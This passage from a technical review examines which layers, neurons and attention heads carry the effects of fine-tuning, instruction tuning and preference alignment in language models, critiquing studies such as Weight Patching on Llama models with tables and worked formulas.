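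They then swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models to see which layers matter, which is grafting on a much larger scale. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers in OLMo 2 13B lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. MMLU is also a poor test for new behaviour, because a base model can already do well on it.

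Restricting training to particular layers had much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues divided each model's layers into five blocks and trained LoRA adapters in only some blocks, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant.

| Model | Blocks trained, counting from the input | GSM8K accuracy | Accuracy with LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Second | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Second to fourth | 30% | 27% |
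| OLMo 2 13B | First | 22% | 27% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Second and third | 32% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Fifth | 13.5% | 19% |

Training the middle of the network worked best for the three larger models, and training only the first or last block did worse than training the whole network. A finer split into ten blocks gave a similar result on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. Training the first block of OLMo 2 13B gave 45.0% accuracy, training the fifth gave 47.7% and training the last gave 38.2%.

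The best choice of blocks differed between models, and comparing many options on the same test exaggerates the advantage of the best one. The 32B model also scored lower than the 7B model, which suggests that the training or testing set-up kept the models from performing as well as they could. The disadvantage of training only the last layers looks more reliable than the exact size of the gains from training the middle layers.

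These results show that the layers that change most in ordinary training aren't necessarily the most useful ones to change. They don't prove that ordinary fine-tuning stores new behaviour in the middle layers, because they only show where training works well when the rest of the model is frozen, and a model trained that way may have to learn the task differently. Nepal and colleagues found that the layers Llama-3.1-8B depends on most for mathematics are also in the middle.

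### Predicting which weights will matter

If neither the base model's important weights nor the largest changes are a reliable guide, it would be useful to predict which weights will matter after training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, explain why this is difficult. They traced circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during SFT and measured how far each connection's importance moved from its starting value. Importance shifted substantially in the attention blocks and much less in the MLP blocks, even on a pronoun task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

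Their distance measure adds up all the changes in the importance of connections, so it would also rise if the same circuit became stronger. However, they found that new components had replaced many of the critical ones in the pronoun task. They conclude that an importance ranking made before training is out of date by the end.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to forecast the later ranking. They call the units they rank "neurons", but define each one as a single entry in a weight matrix. The method starts with a brief trial of SFT, using 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate. This produces a tiny update $d$, which indicates the direction in which training is likely to go. They then estimate how each importance score $E$ would change if the weights moved $K$ times as far in that direction:

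$$E(\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}})\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac12\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+Kd)\big]\cdot Kd.$$

$S$ is the gradient of the importance score with respect to the weights. The formula averages the slopes at the beginning and at the predicted end, then multiplies the result by the distance travelled. For example, if a score starts at 1 and its slope rises from 2 to 4 over a distance of 0.5, the predicted score is $1+3\times0.5=2.5$. Because nobody knows how far training will go, the researchers average the results for ten values of $K$.

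On four small language tasks, the forecast correctly identified 28% to 36% of the 50 most important components or weights in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B, depending on the task. A ranking from the base model identified 18% to 26%. The forecast still missed about two thirds of them, but even a perfect method might not reach 100%, since two complete training runs could produce different rankings.

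The forecast also wasn't made entirely in advance, because Chen, Zhu and Wang chose a suitable range of $K$ for each task by checking which values best matched a fully tuned model. They also used comparisons with fully tuned models to train a tool that predicts $K$ automatically.

In a second test, they trained only the top 20% of weights under each ranking. On arithmetic, the forecast gave 98.8% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for the base model's ranking and 43.8% for a random choice. On logic problems, the forecast gave 98.5%, while the base model's ranking gave 87.5%, slightly below the 88.3% for a random choice.

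Training all the weights gave only 15.7% accuracy on arithmetic. The example questions have seven options, so guessing would get about 14%, and the fully fine-tuned model had evidently learned almost nothing. A different learning rate might have fixed this. The results are therefore good evidence that the forecast selects weights that are easy to train under these settings, but they don't show that it beats full fine-tuning done well.

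### When the size of a change is informative

The size of a weight's change is a fair guide to its importance when the delta is large and a limited share of its entries produce most of the effect. Deng and colleagues found a clear case in MetaMath-llema-7B, whose training included a large body of mathematical text and whose weights had changed by 0.017 on average. They tried four ways of removing part of its delta and measured accuracy on GSM8K each time. With the full delta, accuracy was 64.5%.

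| Changes removed | 10% of the delta | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes | 63.0% | 61.0% | 47.5% | 32.0% |
| Lowest Wanda scores | 63.0% | 62.5% | 54.5% | 32.5% |
| Random, with rescaling (DARE) | 51.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, without rescaling | 52.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the smallest 30% of the changes lowered performance by 3.5 points, while removing a random 30% destroyed the ability almost completely. At 50%, choosing which changes to remove by their Wanda scores, which here multiply the size of each change by the size of its input, worked better than choosing by size alone. As with whole weights, size alone is most misleading where inputs vary widely.

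For the smaller deltas typical of ordinary fine-tuning, Deng and colleagues found that dropping changes at random generally worked better than keeping the largest ones, especially when they removed most of the delta. DARE's rescaling probably explains part of this advantage, since it restores the average size of the total effect. The result also makes sense if the useful effect comes from many similar contributions, because ranking changes by size would then be little help in choosing which to keep.

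Reinforcement learning deltas need more care because many of their entries can be zero. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that success at the task collapsed when only the smallest entries of a reinforcement learning delta were kept, whatever share was kept, and concludes that the largest entries carry the signal for the task. This is plausible, but if 70% of a delta's entries are zero, its smallest half contains no changes, and adding it gives back the base model. Even without any zeros, the smaller half of a set of normally distributed changes makes up only about 20% of their total size. A better test would be whether the largest changes work better than a random set with the same total size.

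The size of the weight changes seems more reliable for comparing whole stages of training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons by importance at successive stages in two model families, OLMoE and Instella. Between the base and SFT models, the median correlation of the rankings was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. It was above 0.99 at every stage after SFT, including preference alignment. This matches Altaf's finding that SFT changed the weights of OLMo 2 1B far more than the later stages did. These correlations cover all the neurons, so they could be high even if the few highest-ranked neurons differed between stages. Chen, Zhu and Wang found little agreement between the base and tuned models among those top neurons.

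## Which weights carry instruction following?

Using Weight Patching, Sun and colleagues found that copying the weights of early MLP neurons from instruction-tuned Llama models into the base model best restored the internal signal for an instruction. Unlike grafting, the method measures an internal signal, because changing a single neuron out of several hundred thousand will rarely change a whole answer. How much it reveals about instruction following therefore depends on how well that signal represents it.

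### Finding the instruction direction

Sun and colleagues used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model has to write entirely in capital letters, avoid commas, add a title, divide its answer into sections, put the answer in quotation marks, or highlight a number of sections. For each task, the researchers used between 406 and 483 prompts, each in one version with the instruction and one without it. They ran both versions through the tuned model and averaged the difference in the residual stream:

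$$v^{(l)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_l(x_i)-z_l(x'_i)\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt with the instruction, $x'_i$ is the same prompt without it, and $z_l$ is the tuned model's residual stream after layer $l$ at one chosen token position. Both versions have the same topic, so the average mostly contains what the instruction adds.

This produces one direction per layer. To choose between them, the researchers added each direction to the base model's residual stream and measured how far its accuracy rose towards the tuned model's. Middle-to-late layers worked best, and the defaults were layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. The researchers also adjusted how much of the direction they added for each prompt. For example, if the tuned model's activations averaged 8 along the direction and the base model's activation was 3, they would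 add 5.

The base models often scored close to zero on these tasks, and adding the direction brought them close to the tuned models. On titles and commas, the steered 3B base model did slightly better than the tuned one. This is good evidence that the direction carries the instruction. It also means the base model's later layers can turn the direction into the right kind of output without any instruction tuning.

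### Copying one component at a time

The chosen layer is called the *anchor layer*. Sun and colleagues measure the signal there as

$$F(M,x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(z(M,x),\,v\big),$$

the similarity between the direction $v$ and the residual stream of model $M$ on prompt $x$. The Weight Patching score is then the share of the gap between the two models,

$$G(x)=F(M_{\mathrm{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\mathrm{base}},x),$$

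that the tuned weights of a component $c$ close, averaged over prompts. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one. If copying a neuron raises it to 0.24, the neuron's score on that prompt is 0.04/0.4, or 0.1. Averaging ratios has a drawback, because a prompt on which the two models hardly differ can dominate the result. With a gap of only 0.01, the same rise of 0.04 would give a score of 4.

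For a neuron, the researchers replace all the weights that belong to it. A neuron in these models adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where $x$ is now the input to the MLP block, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's columns in the two input matrices (called *gate* and *up*), and $d$ is its row in the output matrix (*down*). SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and is close to the input itself for large positive ones.

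For an attention head, they replace only the query and output weights, because replacing the key and value weights could alter other heads too. In many recent models, several heads share one set of key and value weights, with three heads per set in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

### A shortcut for hundreds of thousands of neurons

Llama-3.2-3B has about 229,000 neurons, and Llama-2-13B has about 553,000. Testing each one separately takes days, so Sun and colleagues use a first-order Taylor approximation, the same idea that underlies SNIP. It multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the signal in the base model and adds up the results for the component:

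$$\mathrm{Attr}(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{G(x)}\sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(M_{\mathrm{base}},x)}{\partial\theta_p}\right].$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights. The approximation is exact if the signal is linear in the weights, but the three parts of a neuron multiply each other. Suppose a neuron contributes $g\,u\,d$ to the signal (ignoring SiLU), and tuning raises each factor from 1 to 1.5. The contribution rises from 1 to 3.375, an increase of 2.375. The approximation gives an increase of only $0.5+0.5+0.5=1.5$, because it calculates the effect of each change with the other two factors still at 1.

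The table compares the shortcut with exact Weight Patching, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Overlap of top 20 heads | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact neuron scores | Time with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

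All of these overlaps are far above chance, which is below 0.5% for neurons. But in the largest model, about half of the top 1,000 neurons differ from those an exact test would choose. The decline may not be due to size alone, since the three models are also from different Llama generations.

This matters because nearly all of the neuron rankings come from the shortcut. Sun and colleagues ran exact patching on neurons only to check the shortcut's accuracy and speed. But their later experiments remove or copy whole groups of top-ranked neurons, and those interventions are exact. Ranking errors are unlikely to have created the strong effects below, because they would probably make such a group less effective.

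### Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons

For comparison, Sun and colleagues ran activation patching between the two models on the same prompt, as Prakash and colleagues did when studying object tracking.

On the capital-letters task, the two methods picked out largely different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers and some neurons near them, while Weight Patching favoured neurons in the early layers. The pattern was the same in the 3B, 8B and 13B models.

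To find out why, the researchers ablated groups of top-ranked components in the tuned model and copied the tuned weights of such groups into the base model. They did this separately for components before and after the anchor layer.

| Components | Ablated in the tuned model | Copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the anchor layer, ranked by activation patching | Performance drops sharply | Little recovery |
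| Neurons before the anchor layer, ranked by Weight Patching | Performance drops even more | Much more recovery |
| Heads after the anchor layer | Some matter | Little recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor layer | Performance drops quickly | Large recovery |

The middle heads are necessary but not sufficient. Sun and colleagues think these heads gather a signal from earlier neurons and pass it on. Ablating them stops the signal. Copying their weights into the base model does little, because the base model's early neurons don't produce a signal for them to pass on. Copying their *output* works much better, since it already contains what the tuned model's early neurons contributed. The weight $a$ in the toy refusal model behaved the same way.

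The ten most important heads in the tuned model also gave much more attention per token to the instruction than to the rest of the prompt. The same heads in the base model did this far less, as did random heads in the tuned model. This fits an earlier finding in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) that instruction tuning makes attention heads pick up more word relationships that involve instruction verbs.

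Sun and colleagues also traced the signal backwards from the heads. For each of the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching, they looked for earlier neurons whose weight changes pushed the head's input in a direction that would strengthen the signal. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also selected by Weight Patching, rising to 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. This overlap gives only limited support to the idea that the early neurons supply the middle heads, because both methods multiply weight changes by gradients of the same signal and so would select some of the same neurons anyway.

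Ablating a fairly small group of early neurons made the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it. Ablating late neurons damaged the behaviour more gradually. The late neurons are also easier to interpret, because the vectors they write correspond to recognisable tokens, such as ones related to capital letters on that task.

The role of the late neurons is less clear than it appears from the table. Copying their tuned weights into the base model restores much of the behaviour, but so does adding the instruction direction at the anchor layer while leaving every later weight at its base value. Tuning the late neurons is therefore sufficient for much of the behaviour but not necessary. They may give the tuned model a more direct route to the same output.

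### MLP blocks change more than attention blocks

In all three Llama models, instruction tuning changed the MLP weights more than the attention weights, relative to their original size. The gate matrices changed especially strongly in the 3B model. This pattern agrees with Sun and colleagues' patching results, but they don't treat it as causal evidence, and the experiments on layers and deltas showed that a large change is not necessarily an important one.

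Scoring the neurons by gate weights alone, or by up weights alone, reproduced much of the full ranking, while down weights alone did much worse. So the scores depend mainly on changes to when a neuron is active, and less on changes to what it outputs.

The same contrast between neurons and heads appeared in Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-3B on the capital-letters task. In those models, the researchers ranked components across the whole network without separating early from late ones, so the results support a greater role for neurons than for heads beyond Llama, but provide no evidence on the order of early neurons, middle heads and late neurons.

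Comparing equal percentages of heads and neurons also favours the neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying 5% of the neurons transfers about 106 million weights, while copying the query and output weights of 5% of the heads transfers about 26 million. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from copying about four times as many weights, so a test with equal numbers of weights would be fairer.

### What the method leaves out

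Leaving out the key and value weights is probably the most serious limitation for attention. A head's attention scores come from multiplying queries by keys. Suppose tuning leaves a head's query weight at 1 but raises its key weight from 1 to 3, which raises its attention score for an instruction token from 1 to 3. Copying only the query weight leaves the score at 1, so Weight Patching would show no effect from tuning this head. Yet the researchers observed this kind of shift in attention towards the instruction in the important heads.

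To test this in Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own key and value weights, one could copy all four sets of weights and see whether heads become more important. In the models whose heads share key and value weights, one could copy a whole group of heads together. Until someone runs these tests, the finding that instruction following lies more in neurons than in heads applies only to the weights that Sun and colleagues copied.

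The choice of tasks also limits the result. The researchers kept only the six IFEval tasks whose directions were strong enough to steer the base model, and all six concern the form of an answer rather than its content. The model may handle other instructions through several directions, or through a signal that changes as it writes, and the selection test would have excluded such tasks. The account of early neurons and middle heads may therefore hold only for instructions that a single direction can convey.

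For the tasks the researchers kept, the choice of signal seems to matter little. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.1-8B, they found nearly the same top heads and neurons when they replaced the similarity score with the KL divergence between the patched and tuned models' next-token predictions. Results were also similar when they used the same prompts to extract the direction and test components, and rankings stopped changing noticeably after about 50 prompts.

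### Different instructions use different neurons

The six tasks involve a similar division of labour but share few top-ranked heads or neurons. For each task, Sun and colleagues copied the 2,000 highest-ranked early neurons into the base model and tested it on all six. Recovery was usually greatest on the task they had chosen the neurons for, with some improvement on the others.

Speaking of *the* instruction-following weights would therefore be misleading. Avoiding commas and writing in capitals seem to rely on mostly different changes within a similar overall arrangement. Some weights could still help with every instruction, for example by detecting that a prompt contains one. If they rank below the top 2,000 on every task, comparing only the top of each list would miss them.

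The component scores were also useful for combining fine-tuned models. Sun and colleagues merged versions of Llama-2-13B specialised in instructions, mathematics and code, mixing the deltas for each head or neuron in proportion to its positive scores. If a neuron scores 0.3 in the instruction model and 0.1 in the code model, the merged neuron gets 75% of the first delta and 25% of the second.

The merged instruction and code model scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging. The method had the best average across six benchmarks in three of four combinations, all except code and mathematics. These results suggest that the weight scores help identify which changes to keep. They don't confirm that the scores locate instruction following, because the original instruction model scored only 35.5% on IFEval, and keeping its most important weights intact can't fully explain the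 merged model's much higher result.

### Where the two models' activations diverge

If early weights produce the signal, one might expect the base and tuned models to differ most in their early activations. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found the opposite in Gemma-2-9B. They compared how each layer groups texts. For each text $x$ in a dataset $\mathcal D$, they found the $k=10$ other texts with the most similar activations at the last token, and measured how far the two models agreed:

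$$\frac{1}{k|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big|\,N_k^{\mathrm{base}}(x)\cap N_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}(x)\,\big|,$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of nearest neighbours. If the models share six of a text's ten neighbours, that text contributes 0.6.

On ordinary web text, the base and tuned models grouped texts similarly at every layer. On IFEval prompts, the similarity was much lower in the later layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, or that the developers may have trained only those layers.

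Sun and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that late activations diverge even though the decisive weight changes are early. An early neuron that is active only when a prompt contains an instruction would not affect web text, just as the weight $c$ in the toy refusal model had no effect on prompts in English. On an instruction, the neuron's small contribution would pass through many later components, and the difference could grow along the way. The Gemma comparison covers only one pair of models, and it measures how texts relate to each other, not which weights changed. Subtracting the two models' weights layer by layer would at least show whether the early layers had changed.

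Other experiments narrow down where the difference lies within a prompt. *Represented but misread* describes activation patching between base and SFT models, using a score on which the two differ when they read textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, the base model scored −0.12 and the SFT model −0.50. When the SFT model's activations were copied into the base model at the text's own positions, the base model's score stayed between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tested. Copying the activations at the positions *after* the text brought the score to −0.50 at layer 12 and −0.59 at layer 14. So the two models seem to represent the text similarly, at least for this purpose, but differ in how they use it when they are about to respond.

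The same experiments show a risk of mixing two models. In Apertus, another open model, copying the SFT model's activations into the base model at layer 12 gave a score of −0.48, although the SFT model scored only −0.04. The mixture behaved in a way that neither original model did. A base model with a few tuned weights is also a mixture, so a component with a large effect in Weight Patching may not have as large an effect in the tuned model. Ablating it there, as Sun and colleagues did for groups of components, is a useful check.

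A model's improvement from fine-tuning can also lie in very few directions of its activations. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers compared a base model with a version fine-tuned on a specific task. They copied the tuned model's activations into the base model along the 16 directions in which the two differed most at layer 18, and this recovered about 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance. Copying a different set of coordinates, which describe periodic patterns in the activations, raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. But a change confined to a few directions can come from any number of weights, so this doesn't mean that fine-tuning altered only a few of them.

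### Can a direction exist before the model can use it?

Sun and colleagues took their directions from tuned models. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) used seven pairs of base and tuned models and extracted a direction for explaining by analogy separately from each model. Xu subtracted average activations on prompts such as "Explain [concept] technically" from those on prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy", then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a literal prompt.

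Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and instruction following. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating lowers it sharply. In the tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Simply asking for an analogy gave a higher score of 4.54.

The table shows each model's best score with steering. It also shows how much steering changes the tuned model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, and the cosine similarity between the base and tuned models' analogy vectors.

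| Pair | Base model's score | Tuned model's score | KL in tuned model | Highest similarity between any two layers | Similarity at the tuned model's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.100 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.094 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.059 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.033 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
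| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.069 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in every base model but affects the output only after the model has been trained on enough instruction data. Qwen-2.5's pretraining included such data, which would explain why its base models nearly match the tuned ones. The base Gemma models were not trained on any, and steering them never produced good analogies.

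The scores are weak evidence for this. Base Gemma models hardly follow instructions, rating about 1.2 on that measure. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, the harmonic mean would be only 2.43, so their low scores mostly reflect a general inability to answer questions, as Xu partly acknowledges. The base Qwen-2.5-14B's score of 3.05 doesn't show that steering worked either, since the tuned version scored 2.98 without steering.

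Measuring how far the vector shifts the model's predictions avoids this problem. In the base Gemma models, the KL divergence was at most 0.018 at any layer, compared with 0.086 to 0.100 at the best layers of the tuned versions. This is the best evidence that the direction has little effect before tuning, although Xu's discussion inconsistently describes the divergence in these base models as high. Xu also interprets low divergence differently across models, as a sign that the direction is disconnected from the output in base Gemma but already well connected in the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, where the value was only 0.004. The vectors may also differ in length between models, and a shorter vector would have less effect.

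The similarities between the vectors don't follow the proposed order. Llama's behaviour was between Gemma's and Qwen's, but its highest similarity was lower than either of theirs. Qwen's similarities were near-perfect only for the best-matching pair of layers. At the layer where steering worked best in the tuned model, the Qwen vectors were no more alike than the Gemma ones. Xu also lists Llama 3.1, like Gemma 2, as having no instruction data in pretraining, so the amount of such data doesn't explain why Llama's base model did better than Gemma's.

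Xu's study tested only analogies, so other directions may behave differently. But it suggests how tuning could produce a behaviour without creating a new representation, by changing the weights that connect an existing direction to the output. Sun and colleagues found that such connections already worked in the base Llama models for six formatting instructions, using directions taken from the tuned models. A comparable test would be to add the tuned Gemma's analogy vector to the base Gemma. If the base model began to use analogies, its later weights could already act on the signal, and it lacked only a signal that was strong enough or correctly aligned. If nothing changed, tuning probably had to alter the later weights as well.

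## Which parts of the model carry learned preferences and refusals?

Experiments that copy activations between models or train only some of the layers suggest that preference alignment acts most strongly in the middle of the network. Neither kind of experiment shows which weights store the preferences after ordinary training. The most direct evidence comes from copying weights from safety-trained models into less cautious ones, and it suggests that refusals depend on weights spread over much of the network.

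### A single layer in a small Llama model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful one. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated the margin

$$m=\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Chaudhury then replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the tuned model's and calculated the margin again.

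Copying the tuned model's middle-layer activations into the base model raised the margin, while copying activations from its early or late layers had little effect. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one hardly changed the margin. Two controls, replacing the activations with random noise and copying the base model's activations into itself, also had almost no effect.

The second control only checks the code, since copying a model's activations into itself can't change anything. The noise control is more useful because it shows that disturbing a layer isn't enough to raise the margin. But it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the copied activations contain information about the answer itself. Activations recorded while the tuned model processed the preferred answer raised the margin, and those from the rejected answer lowered it. The same might happen with activations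 from a model that had never been trained on preferences.

The one-way effect also counts against a bottleneck in the middle layers. If the learned preferences had to pass through these layers, overwriting the activations there in the tuned model should have removed the preferences. Those activations may be enough to shift the base model, but they don't seem to be necessary in the tuned one.

The weak effect of the late layers is also odd. Only a rescaling step and the final matrix follow the last layer, so copying the tuned model's whole residual stream at that point should almost reproduce that model's margin. If a middle layer has a much larger effect, the mixture of the two models must favour the preferred answers more than the tuned model does. The mixture of two Apertus models described earlier similarly exceeded both of the models it was made from.

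Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict the gain in margin from how much the two models' activations differed at each layer. Only layer 8 of the 16 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. LASSO tends to keep just one of several closely related predictors, and activations in neighbouring layers are closely related, so this is weak evidence that only one layer matters.

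Even a cleaner experiment of this kind would show where a signal acts but not which weights produce it, as with the weight $a$ in the toy refusal model. The residual stream after layer 8 also contains whatever the earlier layers added, so a signal found there may come from their weights.

The kind of training that produced the effect is also unclear, because the paper describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned but labels it DPO in one figure.

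### Training preferences into part of the network

Another approach is to restrict which weights preference training can change. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA adapters in only some of the layers, using 10,000 preference pairs and three random seeds.

In Qwen, the loss on new pairs started at about 0.693. Training the first nine layers lowered it only to 0.6919, while training layers 13 to 21 lowered it to 0.6753. The best range in Llama was layers 6 to 16. In both models, adapters in the middle third of the layers also had a lower loss than adapters with the same total number of weights spread over every layer.

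The researchers then took a model with adapters in all its layers and switched off the adapters in two thirds of the network. The table shows how much of the improvement in loss remained.

| Adapters kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 15.7% | 49.7% |
| Middle third | 76.5% | 64.5% |
| Last third | 29.1% | 12.7% |

The middle adapters preserved the most in both models. The percentages add up to 121% for Qwen and 127% for Llama, so the thirds must overlap in what they contribute, and the table doesn't show how the learned preferences are divided among them.

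A lower loss didn't always mean better answers. Two language models acting as judges preferred Llama with adapters in every layer to Llama with adapters only in the middle third (layers 9 to 19), but the full set had about three times as many trained weights. With equal numbers of trained weights, they still preferred adapters spread over all layers, even though the middle third had the lower loss. Chen and colleagues also found that switching off the adapters in the first third of the fully trained Llama model lowered a judge's rating by 0.455 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.258 for the middle third. The middle layers are a good place to reduce the DPO loss, but the quality of Llama's answers depended at least as much on early adapters.

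All the adapters were in the attention blocks, so the experiment compared attention blocks at different depths but did not test whether training the MLP blocks would work better.

### Six training methods compared

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal effects of PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. The researchers applied each method to Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, using versions of the same preference dataset. Their "base models" are public instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the comparison measures the effect of additional alignment rather than of all training after pretraining.

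They first trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the preferred answer from the model's activations. At each layer, the probe received the difference between the activations at the final tokens of the two answers. The probes worked best in the early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model and method. The table shows each method's overall effect on the probes and the scores out of 10 that another language model gave the tuned models' answers.

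| Method | Effect on the probes | Llama-3.2-3B score | Qwen3-4B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | Better | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Better | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | Little change | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | Little change | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 2.12 | 5.41 |

How easily probes could read preferences from the activations didn't track answer quality. DPO made preferences harder to read but left answer quality about the same or slightly better. KTO made preferences easier to read without improving the answers. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it, or may use it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

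To see what had changed, Sinha and colleagues trained *crosscoders*, which describe the activations of two models using one shared list of features. Each feature has a direction in the original model, $d_o$, and another in the aligned model, $d_a$. Two quantities summarise how they differ:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d_a\rVert}{\lVert d_o\rVert+\lVert d_a\rVert},\qquad \cos\vartheta=\frac{d_o\cdot d_a}{\lVert d_o\rVert\,\lVert d_a\rVert}.$$

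If a feature's direction has length 1 in the original model and 3 in the aligned one, $\rho$ is 0.75, so training strengthened the feature. A large angle $\vartheta$ means that training rotated the feature's direction. All six methods kept most of the original features. DPO rotated many of the shared features, and ORPO weakened many of them.

The methods' effects also varied by model. ORPO suppressed a selected feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3, whose overall score it barely changed. ORPO also badly damaged Llama's answers, so the weakened features in Llama may result from a failed training run. Repeating the comparison with learning rates tuned separately for each method and model would help separate the effects of the method from those of the settings.

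The evidence on individual features is hard to interpret because the paper describes a dictionary of 4,096 features but plots three numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132. The stated size, the numbering or both must be wrong.

The researchers placed LoRA adapters only on the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention blocks and left the MLP weights unchanged. This is the study's main limit as evidence about which weights carry preferences. MLP activations could still change because their inputs changed, but the study can't show whether ordinary preference training would have relied on MLP weights. The researchers also didn't remove or copy any components, so they describe their results as diagnostic, not causal.

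### Style and alignment features

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied which concepts a model uses to satisfy a preference objective. They froze instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations into features, most of which are inactive at any given token. They then trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken these features at layer 12, using the SimPO loss on preference pairs.

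Another language model sorted the features into categories based on short written descriptions. Alignment features related to concepts such as ethics, honesty and safety, while style features related to punctuation, lists, formatting and the like. Ferrao and colleagues then stopped the adapter from changing the features in one category at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

| Changes blocked | Gemma-2-2B: features | Gemma-2-2B: loss | Gemma-2-9B: features | Gemma-2-9B: loss |
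|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| Style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 1,889 | 3.21 |
| Both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 4,807 | 4.10 |

Dividing each rise in loss by the number of features in the category gives an average effect per feature. By this measure, style features had 36.8 times the effect of alignment features in the 2B model and 4.8 times in the 9B model. However, the losses in the table give a ratio of about 5.5 for the 9B model, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

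The automatic labels were imperfect, so the researchers compared them with a person's labels for 300 features in each category. In the 2B model, only 55.1% of the features labelled as alignment-related belonged there, compared with 93.2% of those labelled as style-related. Suppose all the wrongly included features have no effect. Removing them would then raise the average for alignment more than the average for style, and the ratio would fall to

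$$36.8\times\frac{0.551}{0.932}\approx21.7.$$

The same correction reduces the 9B figure to 3.1. Ferrao and colleagues call this a worst case, but the correction accounts only for features that the labelling wrongly included. In the 9B sample, the labelling also missed 44 of the 67 features that the person considered stylistic. The direction of the result looks fairly secure, particularly for the smaller model, but the exact ratios look uncertain.

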